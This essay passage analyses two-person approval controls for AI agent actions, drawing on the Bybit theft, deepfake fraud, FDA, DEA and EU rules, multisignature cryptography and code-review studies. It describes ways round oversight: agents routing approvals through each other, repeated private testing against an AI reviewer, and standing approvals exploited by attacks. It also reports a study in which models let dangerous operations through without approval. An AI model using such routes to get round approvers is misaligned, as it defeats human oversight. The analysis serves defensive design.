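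ASU also lets an approver tick a box to allow similar actions in future, within limits. This helped a fairly attentive simulated approver, who would otherwise have had to judge each later request. For a simulated approver who approved 30% of requests without reading them, the option raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70%, because a single careless approval covered later actions. AWS advises companies to tie any standing approval to a specific command or resource and, for higher-risk operations, to prohibit standing approvals or renew them regularly. It seems better not to offer standing approval for irreversible actions.

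### What the second device added

Using a phone as a second device made no measurable difference in experiments that compared ASU with a trusted display on the agent's own computer. The attacks had the same success rate in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because only ASU had an option to allow similar actions. But none of the experiments tampered with the computer's display, so they didn't test the attack that a phone is meant to stop, in which someone takes over the agent's computer, changes what appears on it and clicks the button. The passkey on the phone also produces a signature that someone outside the company can check.

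No people took part in the study. The researchers chose the simulated approvers' error rates, and they make no claim about how often real people, who also get tired, would notice an attack. The study also doesn't cover approvers who knowingly approve a harmful action that the display shows correctly. If Ben were Ana's accomplice, effect binding would accurately record his approval, and the backups would still be deleted.

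### Three signers, one false page

Several real approvers can fail together, as they did when thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 21 February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed signatures from at least three authorised people, and the thieves obtained genuine signatures from them.

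Bybit's signers reviewed transactions on a website run by a supplier, Safe{Wallet}. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the attackers compromised the computer of one of Safe's developers and altered the website's code. When Bybit's signers tried to approve a transaction from the targeted wallet, the website showed them the routine transfer they expected but sent a different transaction to be signed, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. The website worked normally for everyone else.

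Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published four days after the theft, blamed signers' compromised devices. CTech reported that the security company Sygnia later found through forensic work that the breach was at the supplier, not in Bybit's own systems.

Effect binding worked at Bybit in the sense that the signatures covered the exact transaction that ran, and nobody could have altered that transaction afterwards without invalidating them. But the page showed a different action from the one it asked the device to sign. The proof by Kodathala and colleagues also depends on the assumption that the two are the same.

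The signers kept their keys on a second device, a hardware wallet, which can show details of a transaction on a small screen before signing it. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, said that all the signers had seen the same false page and that he hadn't checked the transaction on his hardware wallet. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an expert as saying that the signers in general approved without verifying the full details on the device.

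It isn't clear that checking would have helped Bybit's signers. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what a wallet could have displayed, and the true and false transactions differed only in a few technical fields that people find hard to interpret. One field showed that the wallet would run another program's code as if it were its own, but Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of that type the month before. The problem is common to cryptocurrency wallets. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) explains that they often show fragments, such as a recipient's address and an amount, that don't make clear what the signature will authorise.

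### Separate displays for separate approvers

More signers would not have protected Bybit if they had all used the same page. Suppose someone has submitted a harmful action, and k approvers must all agree to it. Let q be the chance that a display is false and m the chance that an approver misses the problem on a true display. Assume that a false display deceives everyone who uses it, and that the approvers otherwise make mistakes independently. If they all use one display, the action passes with probability

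q + (1 − q)mᵏ.

If each approver has a different display, and the displays also fail independently, the probability is

(q + (1 − q)m)ᵏ.

If q = 1%, m = 10% and k = 3, the harmful action passes about 1.1% of the time with a shared display and about 0.13% of the time with separate displays. With ten approvers, the shared-display figure is still 1%, because adding approvers can't bring it below q. These percentages are invented, but q is the lower limit for a shared display whatever the numbers are.

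Three computers that load the same page count as one display here. ASU would have this weakness if several people used it to approve the same action. Ben and Eva would have separate phones, but both would load their pages from the same gateway, so someone who altered the gateway's code could show them both the same false description.

Displays are independent only if different people maintain their software and each display works out the effect from the exact instructions that will run. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes something similar, with independent signers that decode the transaction themselves instead of relying on a shared screen. At Ana's company, Eva could have a small program on a separate device that reads the canonical description, shows it to her, calculates its digest and signs only challenges based on that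 digest. She would need a phone or another device with a screen, since a plain USB key can't show her the description.

The company also has to make sure Eva is asked. If any three of the five approvers are enough, three people looking at the false page can approve the action before she sees it. At least one required approval should therefore come from someone with a separate display, and any approver's objection should stop the action.

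A separate display helps little if nobody can understand it, and some actions are much easier to display clearly than others. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit should have used a wallet limited to the simple transfers it needed, because a device could then have shown each one in readable form. For the same reason, a tool that deletes one named backup is safer to approve than a tool that runs any script Ana's agent writes. Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules, which would work even if every signer trusted the wrong screen.

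All of this costs money, and two programs that interpret the same action may disagree because of an ordinary bug. For most changes, the company could reasonably accept a shared display and reserve the separate one for actions it can't undo.

### Faces on a video call

A video call may not confirm that the right people agree, because the participants can be deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then sent about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to the fraudsters' accounts. Hong Kong police described the case that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

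Seeing several colleagues on the call probably made the request more convincing, but the same fraudsters had faked all of them, so none provided independent confirmation. Ben can still question Ana about the deletion on a call, preferably one he makes to her number in the staff directory. He should give the approval itself from the device the company registered to him, even if everyone on the call has seen him agree.

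## What makes an approver answerable afterwards?

Suppose Ben and Eva, each using their own device, approve Ana's deletion of backups. A month later, a court asks the company for records that existed only in those backups. An investigator will want to know whether the record shows who approved (attribution), whether those people were entitled to approve at the time (authority), and whether someone can question them and, if they did wrong, punish them (answerability).

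A company can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. If Ben moved to another team in the spring and nobody took him off the list of approvers, his name in the log is correct, but he should no longer have been approving deletions. If the company had put agent-42 on the list, the approver in the log would be authorised, but nobody could discipline it. If five directors share one login, nobody can tell which of them used it, even if all five are entitled to approve and the company could discipline any of them.

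### Signatures that belong to one person

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records and signatures that drug makers and other companies use under Food and Drug Administration rules. Under *General requirements* in eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, each signature must be unique to one person and may never be reassigned, and the company must verify that person's identity before issuing it. Users must also certify to the agency that they intend their electronic signatures to be as binding as handwritten ones, which makes it harder to deny later that a signature was binding. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can move it to another record "by ordinary means".

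Part 11 contains an unusual two-person rule for electronic signatures that don't use biometrics. eCFR's *Electronic signature components and controls* requires these signatures to have at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. The company must also run the system so that using someone else's signature "requires collaboration of two or more individuals". For example, an administrator shouldn't be able to reset Ben's password and sign as him without someone else's help. The rule doesn't require a second person when Ben signs a record himself. Biometric signatures have a stricter standard, because they must be designed so that only their owners can use them.

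Part 11 itself lets Ana sign a record alone, whether or not she uses agents. If another rule requires two signatures, her agents probably can't supply them, because each signature must belong to an individual with a verified identity, and "individual" ordinarily means a human being. But while Part 11 forbids two people to share a signature, it doesn't expressly forbid one person to have two. Ana could hold two signatures, each unique to her, and software that counted signatures instead of names would count her twice.

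Ben could also cause trouble by saving his code and password where his agent can use them to sign for him. Anyone who can instruct the agent may then be able to sign as Ben without another person's help, and the company would be breaking the collaboration requirement even if nobody had yet misused the signature. Someone who signs several records in one sitting needs all the components only for the first, but each later signing still needs a component that only that person can use, which rules out a password the agent can use too.

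### Two people to let a doctor prescribe

Part 1311 of the same Title covers electronic prescriptions for controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. Under eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), one doctor signs each prescription, but giving a doctor the power to sign takes two people. In a private practice, one person enters the permission and another approves it using two-factor authentication, for example a password and a separate device. The approver must be registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to prescribe. In a hospital, two people approve a list of doctors and send it to a separate department, where one person enters the permissions and another puts them into effect. That probably means four people, although the text doesn't expressly rule out someone who works in both departments.

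The rules also require someone to check that each doctor's registration and state licence are current. The practice must withdraw a doctor's permission on the day it discovers that the doctor has left, lost a registration or lost the device used for signing.

The software has to record who took each action and prevent anyone from altering the record. It also sends each doctor a monthly log of the prescriptions issued in their name. A doctor who discovers one they didn't sign must report it within one business day. Ana's company could easily do the same by sending Ben a monthly list of his approvals. If he reads the list himself instead of leaving it to his agent, he might notice approvals he doesn't remember giving.

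A doctor who fails to protect their password or signing device can lose their DEA registration, and with it the right to prescribe controlled substances. The doctor can't escape this by changing jobs, so the DEA has a power over doctors that an ordinary employer lacks. Staff may type in a prescription for the doctor to sign, but "the practitioner is responsible" if it breaks the rules. The regulation calls such a helper an "agent", presumably meaning a person, but the principle suits software well because the signer is responsible for the prescription whoever prepared it.

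One doctor with two AI agents could not lawfully grant prescribing access, because the rules require "two individuals", but she might still get past the software. In a private practice, the person who approves the permission must use two-factor authentication, but the person who enters it need not. The doctor could have her agent enter the permission through a receptionist's login and then approve it herself, and the log would show two people. The ban on lending a signing device also refers to "any other person", which arguably leaves out software. However, before signing, doctors must see a statement that only the named practitioner may complete the authentication.

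### Two natural persons

The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the right competence, training and authority. The Act's explanation, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified.

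The rule, Article 14(5), applies only to remote biometric identification, not to other high-risk AI systems. The EU or a member state can also, by law, exempt uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exemption could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

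Article 14(5) will not apply until 2 December 2027, under amendments published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Systems already in use before then are covered only if their design changes significantly. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The words "natural persons" rule out Ana and two agents more clearly than either American text does, because Ana is the only natural person among them. They also rule out two companies, or two accounts of hers. But the article doesn't prevent the person who ran the search from being one of the two, so the operator and one colleague seem to be enough, which is k = 1 under the counting rule.

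It is less clear whether two officers meet the requirement if each asks an agent to compare the faces and then confirms its answer. Two natural persons have confirmed the match, but they can hardly be said to have verified it. The same article asks that overseers be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and officers who simply repeat their agents' answers are a good example. Article 14(5) also doesn't say how software should establish that two people took part, so an organisation would still need the identity checks and device signatures that other approvals require.

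### Which three of the five signed?

These laws all assume that someone can identify who gave each approval, which some cryptographic systems make impossible. In a threshold signature scheme, each member of a group holds a share of one signing key, and enough members together can produce a signature that anyone can check against the group's single public key. Suppose any three of Ben, Eva, Priya, Omar and Lena can approve a deletion. A valid signature shows that three shares were used but not whose, for the same reason that any three correct shares of a split key give the same curve. Five people can form ten different groups of three, and each person belongs to six of them, so without other evidence the investigator can't clear or blame anyone.

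*Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, 2001) explains why attaching a list of the signers' names doesn't prove who signed. If any three of five people can sign, and Ben, Eva and Priya do, they can attach a list that names Priya, Omar and Lena, and the signature will still be valid. Any two such groups share at least one member, so an investigator knows that someone on the list signed, but not who.

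The remedy is for each signer to have their own key and to sign both the message M and the list S of everyone who is signing it. If skⱼ is signer j's private key, each signature is

σⱼ = Sign(skⱼ, (M, S)).

Ben, Eva and Priya then each sign both the deletion and the list {Ben, Eva, Priya}. They can't add Omar because they don't have his private key, and they can't leave out Eva without collecting new signatures. Each of them knows in advance who shares the responsibility. If they didn't sign the list, four people might sign when only three were needed, and a friendly clerk could drop Eva's signature to spare her the blame. However, if Priya goes home before signing, Ben and Eva have to sign again with someone else's name on the list.

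Micali and colleagues call this an accountable-subgroup multisignature. Their scheme combines the signatures into one that is no longer than a single person's, after three rounds of messages between the signers. A company with a dozen approvers hardly needs to save the space, so it can store separate passkey signatures and include the list of names in what each person signs.

A list of names also lets the software apply the counting rule. Suppose Priya is in D because she changed the agents' instructions this morning. With named signatures, the software can remove her and count the rest. With a threshold signature, it can't tell whether she took part. If d of the people in the group are in D, a threshold of t guarantees only

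t − d

independent approvals. A three-of-five signature therefore guarantees two, and the company would have to require four signers to be sure of three independent ones.

Combining signatures can also let one person pass for two. In simple schemes, a public key is a number of the form gˣ, where g is a publicly known number and x is the private key, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. To check a joint signature, the software multiplies the signers' public keys together. If Ben publishes his key Y_B first, Ana can pick a number a and publish

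Y_A = gᵃ / Y_B.

The product Y_A × Y_B is then gᵃ. Ana knows a, so she can sign for both of them without Ben. Micali and colleagues report that attacks during key creation had defeated several earlier schemes, and they designed their own scheme to prevent such attacks. Another protection is to make each person prove that they know their own private key, which Ana can't do for Y_A. *Pairing-based Accountable Subgroup Multi-signatures with Verifiable Group Setup* (Ağırtaş and Yayla, 2022) attaches such proofs to the keys.

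Even a perfect multisignature shows only which keys were used to sign. Micali and colleagues leave it to others to make sure that the key on file for Ben is his.

### Keys that software controls

Ben may also have handed control of his key to software. In an arrangement called key encumbrance, a program decides what the key may sign, while the key still appears to everyone else to be Ben's. The program can run in a protected part of a processor that hides the key even from him. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a cryptocurrency wallet that undermines the usual assumption that individuals control their own keys.

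Encumbrance is more worrying than lending a password because the software can enforce a deal. If Ben sells Ana the use of his password, he can change it the next day or use it to reject her request. If he sells her control of an encumbered key, he can't go back on the sale, so she can safely pay him. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) applies this to online organisations whose members vote electronically. It presents working code for an encumbered wallet and for a "Dark DAO", a scheme for buying votes in secret. It judges the short-term danger to be limited, partly because a few members already hold most of the power in many of these organisations.

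Kelkar, Babel and colleagues (2024), in *Complete Knowledge*, propose a countermeasure called a complete-knowledge proof. An ordinary proof that someone knows a private key isn't enough, because the program holding the key could answer on Ben's behalf. As *DAO Decentralization* explains, a complete-knowledge proof shows that someone has seen the whole key or could have seen it. An encumbered wallet that works correctly can't produce this proof, because once Ben might have a copy of the key, the software can no longer guarantee that he will keep to its restrictions.

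The proof excludes much less than its name suggests:

| What might lie behind Ben's signature | Does a complete-knowledge proof exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Software has the only copy of his key and limits what he can sign | Yes, if the proof system is secure |
| Ben has given Ana a copy of the key | No |
| Ben's agent signs with the key while he is in a meeting | No |
| Ana created the key and registered it under Ben's name | No |
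| Someone has paid or threatened Ben to sign | No |

Ana's company would also have trouble using complete-knowledge proofs, because a good security key never reveals its private key, even to its owner. That protects Ben from theft but apparently leaves him unable to prove complete knowledge. The company would do better to rely on attestation when staff register their keys. Complete-knowledge proofs make more sense for votes among strangers, where nobody can choose the voters' devices.

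### Keeping names from those who might misuse them

A record of who approved what can also help someone who wants to threaten or bribe the approvers. An outsider who learns that Ben, Eva and Priya can authorise deleting backups could threaten their families, and a manager who wants a deletion can see who refused the last one.

Approvers' names should not be hidden from everyone. Micali and colleagues give the example of senior officers who can enrich themselves by signing away a corporation's assets. They would probably do so more often if their anonymity were mathematically guaranteed. Restricted disclosure is a reasonable compromise. Most people can see that enough independent people approved, but the approvers' names are kept in a sealed file.

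Group signatures work somewhat like this. Any member can sign for the group without revealing their name, and a trusted manager can identify the signer if there is a problem. But as Micali and colleagues point out, someone could avoid accountability by destroying the manager's computer. Ana's company could keep a second copy of the file elsewhere and require two people to open it, perhaps the head of personnel and an outside auditor. It could also tell approvers whenever someone looks up their names.

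This protects approvers from outsiders better than from colleagues. The approval software has to identify approvers to count them, so its administrators may be able to find out who they are. Ana knows whom she asked, unless the system picks the approvers and doesn't tell her. If the approvers sign a list of each other's names, they also know who shares the responsibility. That helps with accountability but can be a problem if one of them is a bully.

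A right to refuse does more to counter pressure at work. Ben should be able to reject a request without giving Ana or his manager a reason, and the company could show them only that the request failed. If a manager threatens him, he needs a way to report it without going through that manager. A delay between approval and execution would also let someone who signed under pressure withdraw the approval once it was safe.

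### Blame for decisions nobody could assess

Named approval can also turn the approver into a scapegoat. Suppose Ben has six hours a day for reviews and receives 120 requests, which gives him three minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, he can do 18, and has to reject or postpone the other 102 or approve them without a proper check. When one of those approvals goes wrong, the company has a cryptographic signature that proves Ben approved it, but perhaps no record that he had three minutes to decide, so a better signature would only make him easier to blame.

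Doctors face a similar rule, but in their case it is much fairer. Before signing an electronic prescription, a doctor sees a few facts that they are trained to judge: the patient's name, the drug, its strength, the quantity and the directions for use. A single authentication can cover several drugs for one patient, but the doctor must first mark each one as ready. The doctor also must not sign if the software seems to be malfunctioning. It is reasonable to hold a doctor responsible for a wrong dose that an assistant typed, but it would be harsh to hold Ben responsible for a fault on line 1,400 of a script that Ana's agent finished five minutes earlier.

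The AI Act comes closer to Ben's position. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, and override or stop it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. According to the explanatory text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the system should also give them the information they need to decide whether, when and how to intervene. An employer that provides none of this has a weak case for punishing the overseer, whatever the log records.

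It would help to record the conditions of each decision along with the decision itself, including what the screen showed, how long the request was open and how many others were waiting. The time a request was open is weak evidence that it was reviewed, since an approver could open it and walk away. But a large number of waiting requests could show an investigator that nobody could have checked them all.

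The company could also let each approver state what they checked. Ben might confirm that the script deletes only the listed backups, while Eva confirms that no court case requires the company to keep them. This keeps Ben from being blamed for a legal question he never considered. However, a second person can then catch an error only where their checks overlap. If k = 2 is supposed to mean that two independent people judged the whole action, both need to approve all of it.

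If Ben can reject a request he doesn't understand without harming his career, then by approving it he accepts that he understood it well enough. This largely answers the objection some managers will raise, that these protections let him always excuse an approval by claiming he lacked time or information. But if his manager measures him by how many requests he clears, or asks him to explain every refusal, he isn't free to refuse. The manager who set the target should then answer for the approvals too, so the company needs to record who set it.

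## Does a second person catch wrongdoing, and could an AI reviewer do the job?

Ben may miss the fault in Ana's script even if he has plenty of time and is free to refuse. Eva's approval helps only if she catches some of what he misses. The counting rule can establish that Ben and Eva are different people, but not that they judged the script independently.

Suppose each of them misses 20% of bad changes. If they judge independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If Eva always follows Ben, both miss 20%, the same as if she had never looked. Most pairs are probably somewhere in between. Let m be the share of bad changes that each reviewer misses, and c the share of reviews in which Eva simply copies Ben's verdict. The share that gets past both of them is

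cm + (1 − c)m².

If Eva copies Ben half the time, 12% of bad changes get past both of them. Ben misses 20 of every 100 bad changes, and Eva catches 8 of those instead of the 16 she would have caught by always judging independently.

Two reviewers can also miss the same faults without copying each other, because some faults are harder to see than others. Say half of all bad changes are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each reviewer independently misses 40% of the rest. Each misses 20% overall, but both miss 0.5 × 0.4² = 8%, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent across all bad changes. Choosing reviewers with different expertise should help, since a fault that is hard for a database engineer to see may be easy for a security specialist.

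These calculations assume everyone is honest. If Ana is trying to do harm, the second person must also be unwilling to help her, and the evidence on that is separate.

### How nurses double-check medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing what the first nurse found. In a "primed" check, the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer, for example because a colleague reads out the dose and asks for confirmation.

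Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on children's wards. The nurses nearly always carried out the double-checks that hospital rules required, but the checks were rarely independent. Primed checks, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, were very common. Errors were no fewer or less severe with primed checks than when one nurse checked alone. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

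Westbrook and colleagues also found that errors were less likely and less serious when nurses did double-checks that the rules didn't require. A nurse who asks for a second opinion may have noticed something odd, so the check gets careful attention. But the nurses who ask may also be more careful, and would have made fewer errors anyway. An observational study can't easily separate these explanations.

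Even a check that covers the right step can fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, before anyone gave the drug, but they caught none. In 14 cases, the two nurses went over the incorrect step together and didn't notice the mistake. These were simulated emergencies, and people with more time may do better.

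The wider evidence is inconclusive. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of missed doses by 30%. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, partly because most of the studies hadn't established whether the checks were independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a record that two nurses completed a check doesn't show that they did it independently or paid attention. The obstacles it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the check isn't necessary.

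Approval software usually primes the second reviewer. When Eva opens the request, she sees Ana's explanation and Ben's approval. A company could easily hide both until Eva has recorded her own verdict, although the hospital studies don't prove that this would work for code. Priming is also a reason to doubt that a second approval halves the risk, let alone reduces it to a fifth, as in the calculation for independent errors.

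### When both officials can profit

The four-eyes principle, another name for the two-person rule, is a common recommendation for preventing corruption. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 people in a bribery game. One player offered money to an official, who could take it and then choose whether to do the briber a favour. The favour earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost other people 24. The same players stayed together for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

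In some groups, two officials had to decide jointly. Each first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they disagreed even after that, the honest choice took effect automatically, so either official could block the deal.

With one official, 25% of possible corrupt deals succeeded. Adding a second official raised this to 47% when each received the full bribe, and to 42% when they had to share it. If the two officials had decided independently, each agreeing as often as the single official did, the figure would have been about 6% (0.25²).

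The officials' first choices help explain why. When each received the full bribe, they initially disagreed about 32% of deals, yet 73% of those deals still went through, even though the official who wanted to refuse could have vetoed them. In the messages, players mostly argued about how to keep getting the money, and when someone mentioned the harm to others, an argument for cooperating with the briber usually followed.

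If the first refusal had been final, and nobody had behaved differently because of it, about 24% of deals would have succeeded instead of 47%. That is almost the same as with one official, so the second official still wouldn't have been very useful, but the rule would have removed most of the damage. Approval software can easily collect each verdict before showing it to anyone else, and let one refusal end the request, as Snowflake does. Ana may still talk to Ben before he votes if she knows he is an approver.

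But Schikora's game left out much of what makes a second person useful against an insider. Both officials profited from the bribe without having to ask for it, and neither could report the other or lose their job. Angelovski, Marazzi and Szekely give the example of a bank cashier who wants to steal and, because of the four-eyes principle, has to find a colleague willing to help. Schikora's players didn't have to look for one, because the experiment gave them a partner who would also profit.

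Other experiments have not found the same increase. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) tested whether letting officials talk to each other makes corruption more likely and found no significant effect, which is weak evidence either way. Together, the experiments give a good reason not to assume that two people will restrain each other, but they don't show that a company would be safer with only one.

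### What detected frauds can tell us

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys investigators around the world about frauds people committed against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from January 2024 to September 2025.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
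| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Almost half of the cases involved more than one person, so an insider who needs an accomplice can evidently find one fairly often. But the accomplice was not necessarily a second approver. When ACFE asked who else had taken part, 48% of the answers were other employees, and most of the rest were suppliers or customers.

The 49% doesn't measure how often two-person rules fail, because it leaves out the frauds they deter. If Ana considers stealing but gives up when she finds that she needs Ben, investigators never hear about it. The figures also leave out undiscovered frauds. Collusion may make discovery less likely, because two people can cover for each other, or more likely, because either of them can confess or be careless.

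Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators find 60% of frauds committed by one person and 30% of those committed by several. Collusion would then account for about 66% of all frauds instead of 49%. If the two detection rates were reversed, it would account for about 32%. Nobody knows the real rates, and ACFE says that its data do not represent all occupational fraud.

The losses are just as hard to interpret. ACFE suggests that people working together can get around more controls, which is plausible. But companies also tend to put more controls on larger sums, so a thief may need more help to steal one. Small frauds by several people might also be less likely to reach an investigator. The larger losses in frauds by several people therefore don't show that adding an approver increases the loss.

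A second person might help because each colleague Ana has to approach is another person who might report her. ACFE's report also found that tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and that more than half of the tips came from employees.

### More changes for each reviewer

Reviewers need time to judge independently. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company reached the target about ten months later. By then it attributed around 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

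Compared with early 2025, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
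| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, which understates the change because the total also grew. If the 32% applies to a total 3.1 times as large, the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, since a good change needs no comment, though probably not all of them did.

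The company's usual measures of quality hardly changed. Developers merged roughly the same share of pull requests, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same project. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, because if the thinner reviews had let through a lot of broken code, somebody would probably have had to undo it.

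However, these measures are a poor guide to how carefully reviewers check changes. If Ben approved everything without looking, the merge rate would be high. People revert a change only after they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best response. This works reasonably well for a bug that crashes the website, but a well-hidden backdoor causes no visible trouble. Nobody had a reason to undo the malicious versions of XZ Utils until Andres Freund wondered why his logins were slow. The revert rate could therefore stay flat even if the review process would no longer stop Ana.

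Reviewers at this company also did not treat AI-written changes more leniently than others. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The extra volume of changes seems to have made reviews of all changes, AI-written or not, less thorough.

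This was a single, unusually enthusiastic company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans other than the author typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests it came mainly from a few very productive people. Contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators", presumably because they run many agents, had a review rate below 30%, or about 40% among projects that stayed active throughout. But their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

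Studies of open-source projects disagree. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that contributors closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. It also found that contributions from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the typical project merges almost nothing without review, and that skipping review is becoming less common for agents' work. Method may explain some of the difference, since the second study calculates a rate for each project before combining them, which keeps a few huge projects from dominating the result. Among projects that do skip reviews, the rate of unreviewed merges for agents' work was 69% for changes to tests but 25% for bug fixes, so people seem to be choosing which changes need review.

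There is also some evidence that agents' work gets closer attention. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than people's did, though all five agents' pull requests merged faster. However, comments are a sign of human attention only if humans write them, and review bots wrote about half the comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

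### What an AI reviewer offers

Companies already use AI to do some of the reviewing when people can't read everything. An AI reviewer can start as soon as Ana submits her script and read all of it, including line 1,400, even if hers is the hundredth request of the day. At He and colleagues' company, automated review overtook human review in coverage within months of the new target, which no realistic amount of hiring could have achieved.

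There is also a case for AI reviewers besides their speed. Ana's manager can't threaten an AI reviewer's career. It has no bank account to receive a share of the proceeds, so the bargaining in Schikora's game would not have worked on it. When language models saw a trustworthy description of the action in experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, they refused nearly all harmful requests, far more than a human reviewer who skims and approves would refuse.

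An AI reviewer can read every line and still judge inconsistently. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then asked them to decide each case several times. The models let most of the dangerous operations through and often gave different answers to the same case. One model treated a bare request to carry out the operation as approval. These results differ greatly from those of Kodathala and colleagues, probably because the models had different information and a different task. A company can't assume that a model that does well in one setup will do well in its own.

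Jing concludes that a model may not follow an instruction, and that a separate program with fixed rules should decide whether an operation may run. Such a program gives the same answer every time, and arguments can't change it. But fixed rules can't determine whether a permitted deletion is sensible, so a company would still want someone to review it.

### Why an AI review is not a second person's approval

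GitHub offers an option to count Copilot's approval like a teammate's, which treats a good review as equivalent to a second person. One problem, as with agent-42, is that whoever writes the reviewer's instructions may control its vote. If a central team writes them, Ana can't change the vote. But the team can change it for every request in the company at once, while a corrupt human reviewer affects only the requests that reach them.

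Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes because they have the same training, so approval from three copies may be little better than approval from one. The extra approvals may add something because answers vary from run to run, but random variation helps much less than different knowledge would. Using models from different companies might help, though they could still miss the same problems if they were trained on much of the same material.

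A company can measure how often two reviewers miss the same faults by planting some. Suppose it gives two AI reviewers 100 changes, each with a known fault. Each reviewer misses 20, and 17 of those faults are missed by both. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only about 4. The second reviewer caught just 3 of the 20 faults that the first one missed, so it adds very little. The company could run the same test on an AI reviewer and Ben. The test takes little work and is more useful than measuring each reviewer's accuracy separately.

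Tests with planted faults don't measure how well a reviewer does against someone who can practise. Ana can't try version after version of her script on Ben in private, but she can do that with an AI reviewer if she has access to the same model, and then submit only the version it approves. The company would see one request and one approval. Other copies of the model would probably approve the script too, since she has in effect searched for a fault the model misses.

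Agents can also approve their own work indirectly. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, separation of duties works because a human can't approve their own request, whereas agents can do so "by routing through each other". This slightly overstates the contrast, since people with two accounts can also get around the rule, but agents make the route much harder to see. Suppose agent-41 sends the deletion script to Ben's agent. Ben's agent passes it to a shared security agent, which asks another agent to test the script and relies on the result. If that last agent is agent-44, which agent-41 started, then the approval relies on a test by one of Ana's own agents. The log shows an approval from Ben's agent, without Ana's name next to it.

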